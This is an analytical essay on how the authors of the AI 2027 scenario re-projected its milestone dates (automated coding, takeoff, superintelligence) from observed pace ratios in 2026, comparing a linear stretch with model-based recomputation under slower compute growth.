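# Re-projecting a forecast's dates at the observed pace of progress

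## AI 2027 and the dates being redrawn

When a forecast puts dates on a chain of events, people can check the early dates against what happened. Sometimes they find that events are arriving in roughly the forecast order, but more slowly. The later dates are then too early, though the forecast may still be worth keeping. Forecasters could push all the remaining dates back by the delay so far, push the distant ones back further than the near ones, or decide that the later events have different causes from the earlier ones and work out their dates afresh.

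The fullest public case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, period by period, how AI might go from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to systems far beyond human ability about two and a half years later. They graded the scenario in February and August 2026, found that progress had run at about 65% and then about 75% of the forecast pace, and each time used that figure to recalculate the remaining dates.

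### The scenario and its original dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, recalled in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them later in 2024, Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the events, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

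AI 2027 states predictive accuracy as its goal. A panel beside the text shows numerical forecasts that change as the reader scrolls, and without these numbers the scenario could not be graded.

The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever real company leads. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that speeds up AI research, so the key quantity is *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. In early 2026 OpenBrain's uplift in algorithmic research is 1.5, meaning one week of research with AI help yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The main dates are as follows.

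| Date in the scenario | What happens | Uplift in algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The public gets its first AI agents, impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in use | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest datacentres yet and trains Agent-1, which is good at helping with AI research | |
| Early 2026 | Coding automation begins to pay off inside OpenBrain | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | AI starts to take some jobs; the market for junior programmers is in turmoil | about 2 |
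| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research, and most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| End of 2027 or early 2028 | Superintelligence | |

The last row is vague because the authors' descriptions differ slightly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) places the climb from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts superintelligence "by early 2028", and AI Futures Project's index of the supporting research also puts it in 2028. The difference of a few months matters because the whole climb lasts only roughly nine to twelve months, counting from March 2027, so the choice of end point changes its length by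 up to a third.

The authors were more confident in some of these dates than others. They based their forecasts through 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, they expected AI's own contribution to AI research to speed up progress, and they had to guess by how much. They called the 2027 stretch roughly their median guess for how long this faster progress would take, and added in *AI 2027* that it could plausibly go "up to ~5x slower or faster". People have been able to grade the better-grounded forecasts through 2026, but the dates they most want to redraw are the later ones that depend on this guess.

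### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 treated 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, the *mode* of its authors' forecast. Their *median*, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, was later. The title nonetheless gives many readers the impression that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

The two come apart whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 25% in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, and scatters the other 47% thinly over the decades after that. Her most likely year is 2027, by a wide margin. But her running total only passes 50% during 2029, so that is her median. (The numbers are invented.)

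The authors' actual forecasts for the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, had a long tail of later dates. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2030 and their modes from 2027 to 2028. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supporting paper on this milestone, gives Lifland's overall median as 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's as 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2040. Those figures assume no large catastrophe, no major supply disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies.

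The scenario is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. His median slipped to 2028 before publication, but by then moving the takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting, as Lifland told AXRP. Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly.

So stretching the scenario's dates gives a new date for a faster-than-median story, not the authors' new median, and comparing the two leads to mistakes. In January 2026, several newspapers reported how far Kokotajlo's timeline had slipped by comparing the old 2027 mode with newer median figures. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects this comparison. Comparing medians with medians, his forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning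 AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 adds a year of slippage that didn't happen.

Medians also move for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is advancing. When the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved roughly three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of that shift to better modelling than to new evidence. The old model, for instance, had left out diminishing returns to software research. Measuring AI's pace against the scenario would not capture these modelling changes.

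### Milestones and measures

The redrawn dates attach to a few milestones with exact definitions, and some of the definitions have changed since April 2025.

The original coding milestone was the *Superhuman Coder* (SC). Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 such engineers would need 15,000 agents, each averaging one hour on a task that takes its best engineer 30 hours. The definition covers building and running experiments, but not deciding which ones are worth running.

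Since December 2025 the group has mostly used the *Automated Coder* (AC) instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AC is similar to SC but a lower bar, because it doesn't require agents to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. The scenario's March 2027 date is for SC, so re-projecting that date and treating the result as a date for AC would, if anything, put AC a little late.

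A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) can automate all of AI research. This requires research taste, the authors' term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AC can code up an experiment on request, but a SAR can also judge, as well as the company's best human researcher, whether the experiment is worth the computing time. A company would rather rely on SARs alone than on its best human researchers without AI. In the 2025 scenario, a SAR, like an SC, also had to meet requirements for 30-fold speed and numbers, which the current definition drops.

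*Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines "much better" as a gap between the ASI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. In law, for example, the ASI would have to be twice as far above the best lawyer as the best lawyer is above the median one.

*Takeoff* is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and the *takeoff window* is the pair of dates on which it starts and ends. In the scenario, takeoff starts in March 2027 and ends around the end of that year. The authors' newer model splits takeoff at SAR. Before that point, progress depends on how much automated coding helps and how quickly AI acquires research taste. Afterward, AI systems improve their successors without needing human researchers.

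Coding uplift in AI 2027 is much larger than research uplift. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because experiments still take time and chips, and more code brings diminishing returns. The uplift to AI progress as a whole is smaller still, because algorithms account for only about half of ordinary progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI does not yet speed up. Averaging an algorithmic uplift of 10 with 1 for computing power gives (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, close to the "about 5x" that AI 2027 gives for June 2027.

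*Effective compute* combines those two halves by multiplying the computation used to train a model by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains a new model with ten times the computation of its last one, using methods that need only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises 30-fold. Slower growth in chips can therefore hold back effective compute even while algorithms improve on schedule.

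The group has mainly measured coding ability by the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The AI itself may take far less time. The success rate has to be stated because the same system has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, Claude Opus 4.5, which for a while had the longest horizon METR had measured, could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours.

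We can use quantities like these to compare the scenario with the world by calculating the *pace ratio*, r, which is observed progress divided by predicted progress over the same period. If a test score was forecast to rise by 20 points in a year and it rose by 10, r is 0.5 and progress was half as fast as forecast. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and a ratio above 1 means it is ahead.

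### The four-step method

The authors described their procedure in a footnote to the February 2026 grading, and Kokotajlo repeated it almost word for word that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecaster writes down a specific trajectory, with dates, for the years ahead, and compares it with events after some time has passed. She continues only if events are broadly following that trajectory, in which case she estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario and makes the rest of her forecast "correspondingly faster or slower".

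A forecast's dates can be re-projected only if it gave a specific trajectory in advance. A forecaster who writes only that AI will improve quickly gives no predicted pace to compare with the observed one. *AI 2027* gave figures for such things as benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power at stated times, so its authors could compute the ratio of observed to predicted progress after ten months and again after sixteen.

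A pace ratio measures speed along the scenario's path and means little if the world has taken a different one, so the re-projection also depends on checking direction. In February, AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. It also recorded misses. It had given the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real lead looked more like zero to two. By August it reported a larger miss. The scenario has China merging its AI research into one national effort in mid-2026, and nothing of the kind seemed to have happened. Kokotajlo still considered events roughly on track, but slower.

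That reading seems fair for AI capabilities, which are what the redrawn dates concern. But it is a judgement by the people who wrote the scenario, and they don't say what result would count as veering off. An outsider who gave more weight to the missed prediction about China could stop at this step and not redraw the dates.

The last step is the most ambiguous because someone with a pace ratio and a list of future milestones could adjust the milestones' dates "correspondingly" in three ways.

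A *linear stretch* divides every interval between a start date (t0, usually the day of publication) and a milestone by r, so at half speed (r = 0.5) each remaining event falls twice as far from t0 as in the scenario. Recomputing the takeoff window means fitting a model of AI progress to the observed pace and using it to calculate the dates, allowing for changes such as slower growth in computing power or greater help from AI itself. Matching the present to the scenario means finding the scenario position (s), the month in the scenario that most resembles the present, and counting forward from there.

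## The case for stretching every date by one factor

A linear stretch is the simplest way to redraw the dates. It needs only a start date, a pace ratio and the scenario's own dates, and takes a minute to work out on paper. The AI Futures Project used this method in February, April and August 2026 but never relied on the result alone.

### The formula

Call the amount of change that the scenario packs into one year a scenario-year. If the world is moving at pace ratio r, it gets through r scenario-years in each calendar year. A milestone that the scenario dates to T lies T − t0 scenario-years from the start date, so the world needs (T − t0) / r calendar years to reach it. Adding that to the start date gives the new date, T':

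T' = t0 + (T − t0) / r

A ratio below 1 moves the dates later, and a ratio above 1 moves them earlier. Events keep their order and relative spacing, but more distant dates shift by more. At r = 0.75 every interval becomes a third longer, so a milestone three years out slips by a year and a milestone three months out slips by one month.

### How the authors used it

In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that real-world progress was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. It used 75% for its projection. A footnote gives the calculation for the Automated Coder (AC): (2027-2025.25)*(1/.75)+2025.25. The scenario came out at the start of April 2025 (2025.25), and the footnote puts coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. Dividing 1.75 by 0.75 gives 2.33 years, which moves the date to 2027.58, or about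 the start of August 2027. The update calls this mid-2027.

Kokotajlo also tried a slower pace of 60%. The interval then becomes 1.75 / 0.6 = 2.92 years, so AC arrives at 2028.17, the start of March 2028 (arithmetic). He gives this as early 2028 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The February grading applied the same reasoning to the whole takeoff. AI Futures Project had measured a pace of about 65% and described the scenario's takeoff as filling 2027, so the two dates to stretch are 2027.0 and 2028.0:

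- Start of takeoff: 2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.65 = 2027.94, around the second week of December 2027.
- End of takeoff: 2025.25 + 2.75 / 0.65 = 2029.48, late June 2029.

These calculated results match the published window of "late-2027 to mid-2029". The table extends the calculation to the other pace ratios the group has mentioned, and all of its dates and lengths are calculated.

| Pace ratio | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length of takeoff |
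|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario) | January 2027 | January 2028 | 12 months |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 0.70 | October 2027 | March 2029 | 17 months |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18.5 months |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 | 20 months |

The stretch delays takeoff and also lengthens it, from 12 months to about 18.5 at the February pace (last column). Anyone who accepts the later end date of mid-2029 is therefore accepting two different claims: that companies will take longer to automate coding, and that AI will then improve itself more slowly than the scenario's authors guessed.

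Small changes in the ratio also shift distant dates more than near ones. When the group raised its estimate from 65% to 75%, the stretched start of takeoff moved about four months closer and the end moved nearly seven months closer (arithmetic).

The footnote uses 2027.0 as the milestone date, but the scenario reaches its superhuman coder (SC) two months later, in March 2027. The footnote gives no reason for using the start of the year. A somewhat earlier date is defensible because AC is a lower bar than SC, or the authors may have rounded. With a date of 1 March instead, the 75% pace puts the coding milestone in late October 2027, almost three months later than the published calculation (arithmetic). The choice of date may also explain a small inconsistency. In April 2026 AI Futures Project wrote that at 65% of the scenario's pace AC would come in 2028, although its February window had takeoff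 beginning in late 2027 at the same pace. Stretching a March 2027 milestone at 65% gives mid-March 2028 (arithmetic).

Month-by-month dates also allow a finer projection. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supporting paper on this part of the scenario, includes a table that puts the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. At 75% of the forecast pace, these dates work out to May 2028 and October 2028, counting from the start of each month. Measured with monthly dates, takeoff lengthens from nine months to twelve. People who agree on the formula and the ratio can therefore still get results several months apart, depending on which of the scenario's dates they use. A different start date would also change the results.

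### Where the world stands in the scenario

The same reasoning can be run backwards to say which month of the scenario the world has reached. Since the start date, now − t0 calendar years have passed, and the world has covered r scenario-years in each of them. Its scenario position is therefore

s = t0 + r × (now − t0)

The second grading was on 16 August 2026, about 1.375 years after the start of April 2025. At r = 0.75, the world had covered 1.03 scenario-years by then. That works out to 2026.28, or roughly the second week of April 2026 in the scenario, which put the world four months behind.

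Stretching the dates puts AC in August 2027. At three-quarters of the forecast pace, progress falls further behind each month, and it reaches the scenario's January 2027 stage seven months late (arithmetic). Adding those four months to every remaining date would instead put AC in early May 2027. A fixed delay would make sense if a single setback had caused the four-month delay and progress had then returned to the forecast pace.

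The scenario position also affects how to grade recent predictions. In August, AI Futures Project counted the scenario's mid-2026 merger of Chinese AI research as a miss. But if the whole story is running at 75% speed, events that the scenario dates to mid-2026 work out to about December 2026. A forecaster who accepts the stretch should wait before calling that prediction wrong, at least if political events slow by the same factor as technical ones, which isn't obvious.

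### What the stretch assumes

A single factor applies the same ratio to every kind of progress, but the scenario's measures moved at different speeds in 2025. AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, a little ahead of the forecast $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation, however, didn't reach $500 billion until October 2025, while the scenario had the leading company reaching that value by June. Averaging such measures gives a reasonable summary of the past, but it gives a good date for AC only if coding automation advances at about the average speed. If coding automation depends mainly on whichever input is growing slowest, the stretched date will be too early.

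The ratio also has to stay constant. The group's estimate rose from 65% in February to 75% in August, and both figures are averages since April 2025. If the February figure covers progress to the end of 2025 and the August figure covers progress to mid-August 2026, the pace in between works out at about 87%. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the group dropped several old predictions from the August calculation. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate to conclude that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. If that is right, a forecast stretched at a constant 75% was out of date within three months.

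The assumption that the ratio carries over into takeoff seems the hardest to defend. The observations come from a period when people still did most of the research. The scenario's takeoff depends on what happens after AI takes over much of that work, and its authors estimated takeoff's length separately. For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans working alone would need about four years, with a 15% chance that the first SC would already be good enough. They also guessed that AI would speed up algorithmic progress 5-fold at the start of the step and 25-fold at the end. A simulation combining these guesses gave a median of 0.3 years. In 2025 benchmark scores and OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than the scenario had forecast, but that is hardly evidence that the four years should have been six, or that the 5-fold speedup should have been 3-fold. The stretch still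 lengthens this step by the same proportion as everything else.

The AI Futures Project didn't fully accept this assumption either. In the February grading, it expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and its model moved the window to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

Finally, the method works only if progress on the measured quantities leads to the milestones. A company could hit every revenue target in the scenario by selling useful assistants and still be far from replacing its engineers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a 2026 essay, raises a version of this objection about benchmarks. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, whereas real research work is messier. According to the essay, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than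 the scenario implied. If benchmarks overstate AI progress in this way, a pace ratio that relies on them will be too high and the stretched dates too early. Including uplift among the measures helps, since uplift is closer to what drives the scenario, but the group has to estimate it from surveys and a few studies.

### Why use it anyway

Experienced forecasters stretch every date by one factor even though doing so requires four strong assumptions. The best reason for it is that the alternatives also require assumptions, often more of them.

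The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* predicts AC from coding uplift, on the assumption that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028, the same date the group's online calculator shows. Every input is contestable. For present-day uplift alone, the evidence Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

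The group's older method, based on time horizons, has a worse problem. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to AC, and AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite one does. A linear stretch avoids that question because the scenario has already put a date on coding automation. The forecaster only has to work out how fast the world is moving toward it, without building a new model or deciding how much uplift is enough to replace a software engineer.

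She also keeps whatever the original forecast got right about how events fit together. She can't work out from a revenue trend how long the step from automated coding to automated research will take, but a scenario includes an estimate, even if it's rough. Fitting a new curve to each milestone would discard that work.

Another advantage is that Kokotajlo and colleagues committed to their predictions in 2025 and set out to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". A later forecaster therefore can't pick whichever trend supports her current view and claim to have been following it all along. She can still choose how to average the measures, and the group decided after the fact which old predictions to drop, but she has less freedom than someone designing a model from scratch in 2026.

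AI Futures Project also values the stretch as a check on its other methods. In February it called grading the scenario "an additional method of forecasting AI timelines", meant to complement its existing ones. By August its model had three ways of setting the AC date, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that they gave nearly the same answer. The stretch gave him mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on the pace, which he called an "interesting convergence" with the other three.

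The agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if people outside the group had produced the fourth estimate. The group fixed the scenario's dates before any of the recent data existed, but the pace ratio depends on that data. Revenue and uplift are inputs to both the grading and the model, so an error in the group's estimate of current uplift would push both forecasts in the same direction. The same few people also wrote the scenario, graded it and chose the model's parameters. In the August update, they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views when choosing those parameters, though they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

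People also apply this idea informally to forecasts that contain no scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd judged that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, which works out to a pace ratio between one-third and 1. That range is so wide that it is more useful for discounting confident claims than for dating events.

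### How much weight Kokotajlo gave it

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the stretched date. AI Futures Project gave more prominence to other reasons, including faster growth in time horizons and his view that a one-year horizon, rather than a three-year one, might be enough for AC.

Kokotajlo's August forecast shows more precisely how much weight he gave the stretched date, because he stated the size of his adjustment. He started from the model's date for AC, became slightly more confident because its three versions agreed, and moved the date one month earlier to account for the 75% pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the resulting median as November 2027, so the date before that adjustment must have been around December. The stretched date was the start of August 2027, roughly four months before the model's, so he moved about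 a quarter of the way toward it (arithmetic).

One month is small compared with his uncertainty. He gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, a range of more than three years.

His restraint seems reasonable, because the scenario was already faster than the median and its stretched dates are probably still early. Lifland and Halstead, who wrote the update with him, don't list the stretch among their adjustments. Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029.

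## The case for recomputing the takeoff window with a model

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project stretched the scenario to match the observed pace of progress and got a takeoff window of late 2027 to mid-2029. But the group expected leading companies to add computing power and research staff more slowly in the coming years, and this slowdown would affect a takeoff that starts later. After adjusting for it with a model, the group put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead.

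A pace ratio measured in 2025 can't capture a slowdown that comes afterward. To allow for one, a forecaster needs some account of how chips and people produce AI progress. The group already had one, the AI Futures Model, which it had released in December 2025.

### Leaner years

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), by Thomas Kwa, cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and gives a rough version of the input forecasts. He projects that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with growth continuing to slow until it reaches 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows by only 10% a year after that.

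Under these assumptions, a company that begins a two-year takeoff in January 2027 finishes with nearly seven times its initial computing power and four times its initial staff. If it begins in January 2030, it finishes with just under four times the computing power and 1.2 times the staff (arithmetic). Kwa meant his compute figures to match the group's only after 2030. The group's own inputs must slow down before then, because including the slowdown delays even the start of takeoff, in 2028.

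*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides some outside support for the idea that this matters a lot. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. This is a strong effect, because algorithms would make up for part of the lost compute if they kept improving at their old rate. The paper tests one piece of the theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the relationship is the same even though the families use different algorithms. This is decent evidence that compute drives time horizons, but comparing models within a family doesn't show whether algorithmic progress would also slow down.

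The timing of the slowdown is also uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead said that the group hadn't revised its input forecasts since December and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had then. If companies keep expanding quickly through 2028, most of the stretched takeoff will be over before the slowdown begins, and the stretched window will need little correction.

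### How the model turns inputs into dates

The AI Futures Model simulates the leading AI company. A forecaster supplies the company's computing power and human workforce over time. The model divides the computing power in fixed shares among training new AIs, running experiments and running AI coders. The training share and the company's software determine its effective compute, a proxy for how capable its AIs are.

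The share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute, where the company reaches the Automated Coder (AC). In the December version, the group found that level by extending the trend in time horizons to the length it thought AC would need. Before AC, the tasks that AI can't do hold up the others, because extra work on one coding task only slightly makes up for a shortage on another. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns. By default, quadrupling the coding labour only doubles its effect.

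The model then calculates how fast the company can run experiments from its coding labour and the computing power set aside for them. How much the company learns from them depends on its research taste. A human researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment she selects as the median researcher. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AIs replace the researchers they surpass. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AIs are replacing only its weakest researchers, and much faster once they are better than everyone.

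Multiplying the rate of experiments by taste gives research effort, which improves the software. If S is software efficiency and β is how quickly further improvements get harder to find, then

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

For example, if β is 0.5 and the company's software has become 100 times as efficient, the company needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it at the same rate. In the model, AI speeds up its own development because better software raises effective compute, which leads to more automated coding and better taste, and therefore to more research effort.

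The feedback may be too weak to keep accelerating. The AI Futures Project's 2025 takeoff model assumed that each doubling of research uplift would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before, even with no additional computing power, so ten doublings would take only about 3.2 times as long as the first. In the newer model, with Lifland's median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, so ten doublings work out to about 26 times the length of the first. Takeoff goes faster than this in practice, because companies keep adding chips and coding automation still helps a little. But a takeoff that can't accelerate on taste alone depends much more on new chips, so it lasts longer if they arrive more slowly.

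Lifland was far from certain about this. In 38% of the simulations with his parameters, successive doublings do get faster on taste alone, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the 2025 model. A slowdown in chip supply would presumably matter less in those cases.

### Running the model twice

The AI Futures Project's usual model parameters produce its own forecast, not a slower version of AI 2027, so the group had to adapt the model to redraw the scenario's dates. A footnote to its February grading describes the method. The group switched off the slowdown in compute and labour growth and adjusted the parameters until takeoff fell on the stretched dates. It then switched the slowdown back on and read off the new dates. It changed nothing else between the two runs, so the difference between them comes entirely from slower growth in compute and labour.

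| | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length of takeoff (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown off | late 2027 | mid-2029 | about 18 months |
| Slowdown on | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about 24 months |
| Difference (arithmetic) | about 6 months | about 12 months | about 6 months |

The end of the window moves twice as far as the start because the company loses about six months on the way to AC and about six more between AC and superintelligence. Because dates like "mid-2028" are imprecise, either figure could be off by a couple of months.

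The recomputed dates imply that the group expected progress to slow from 65% of the scenario's pace to an average of about 50% from January 2026 on. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world had reached about late September 2025 in the scenario by the end of 2025. That left 1.26 scenario-years until the start of 2027, which the stretch uses as the arrival date for coding automation. The recomputed window allows two and a half calendar years for that period, then two years for a takeoff that takes one year in the scenario. Dividing scenario time by calendar time gives about half the scenario's pace for both periods.

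By August there was no sign of a slowdown. The group's estimate of the average pace since publication had risen to 75%, which put the world at about April 2026 in the scenario. By simple arithmetic, the pace would have to drop to a little under 40% from then on for AC to arrive as late as mid-2028. That could happen if growth in inputs slows sharply, and the group had warned in February that slower growth in effective compute would not necessarily feel like slower progress. Still, by August the recomputed start date looked too late. The August update didn't repeat the two runs.

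The AI Futures Project had also estimated the effect of slower inputs in December, when comparing its new model with the old one. With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group attributed about one year of that to lower forecasts for compute and labour. This is twice the delay to the start of takeoff in the February runs, as one might expect for a milestone several years further into the period of slower input growth.

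Many combinations of parameters could put takeoff on the stretched dates, which is a weakness of the procedure. A forecaster could assume that automated coding helps a lot and AI acquires taste slowly, or the reverse. Both versions could match the stretched window while inputs grow quickly but respond differently when growth slows. The group gave only one pair of runs, so the six- and twelve-month figures are one plausible answer out of a range that nobody has published.

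### Comparing the window with the authors' medians

Neither author's own forecast matched the recomputed window. The table gives their median dates for AC.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In February the recomputed window had takeoff starting in mid-2028, more than a year before Kokotajlo's median and more than three years before Lifland's. These dates can all be reasonable, because the group tuned the model to a scenario that was already faster than its authors' medians and then slowed it down. The authors based their medians on their best guesses about each parameter and allowed for the possibility that AI progress stalls. In December Kokotajlo thought there was a 6% chance that AGI wouldn't exist in 2050.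 Possibilities like that make a median later but don't affect the re-projection of a single scenario.

They also differed on how long takeoff would last. In February Kokotajlo's median was about one year and Lifland's about two, compared with two years in the recomputed window. Kokotajlo therefore expected takeoff to start later and take less time than in the window. An early start followed by a slow takeoff is unusual even in the model. When AI automates coding early in a simulation, takeoff is usually fast too, because some of the same parameters affect both. The group got this combination because it had tuned the first run to a takeoff that the stretch had already lengthened.

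Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early starts and fast takeoffs go together. In December he told readers that part of him expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast, since companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. A company starting takeoff in 2029 might be adding chips more slowly than one starting in 2027, but it would own many more of them. The delay makes takeoff slower if its speed depends mostly on how quickly a company can expand during it, but could make it faster if a large existing stock of chips is enough for AI to improve itself rapidly. The two runs point to a slower takeoff, but the answer depends on the least certain part of the model.

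In April Kokotajlo's AC median moved to mid-2028, when the recomputed window starts. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR updated its tests and evaluated newer models. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. The match doesn't do much to confirm the window, because the two dates rest partly on the same evidence. The February grading had already adjusted for METR's updated tests, and the 65% pace it found was one of the group's reasons for the April change.

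The August medians are for a slightly different question than the earlier ones. Before then, the authors hadn't settled whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nothing but technical limits slowed companies down. In August they chose the second. That change alone would have moved an author's median earlier if he had previously allowed for regulation.

A reader also can't calculate a takeoff window by adding an author's median for takeoff to his median for AC. In January, Lifland's medians for AC and AGI were about three years apart, but his median for all of takeoff, which continues past AGI to superintelligence, was only about two years. Both his forecasts had long tails of late outcomes, and adding the medians of such skewed forecasts doesn't generally give the median of the total.

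### Hardware research and training time

The model lets AI improve software but not chips, which probably makes its takeoffs too slow. If AI could design better hardware and help produce more of it, companies would have more computing power during takeoff than the input forecasts include. The group acknowledged in the February footnote that modeling this effect would shorten takeoff.

Lifland's January forecast suggests that it could matter a lot. The AI Futures Project reports that he put AC about a year and a half later than the model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. He dated AGI earlier because the model omits automated hardware research and automation in the wider economy. Added together, the two adjustments make the gap between his AC and AGI medians about three years shorter than the model's.

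The recomputed window can't be three years too long, because its whole takeoff lasts only two. Lifland was correcting a model whose typical takeoff, with his parameters, lasted about five years. Halstead made a similar correction in August by capping the time from AC to AGI in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. None of his caps would shorten a two-year takeoff. So the omission is a good reason to doubt takeoffs of five years or more, but a weaker reason to doubt the February window, unless AI can increase the supply of chips within months.

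The August version of the model corrected an omission that had made takeoff too fast. In the older version, the company's best AI improved as soon as researchers found a better algorithm. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training run that the company needs before it can benefit, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The February window came from the older version. Repeating the two runs with the new version could make the window end later, though a takeoff that already lasts two years should be less affected than one lasting a few months.

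New evidence about research taste suggested a faster takeoff. Lifland raised his estimate of AI taste's rate of improvement by about a tenth (arithmetic) because of early results from an evaluation that P-Zero Research was preparing. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in the preliminary results on tasks with checkable answers. Those tasks may be easier than others, since much of research taste consists of choosing directions that nobody can check for months.

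### How far to trust the model

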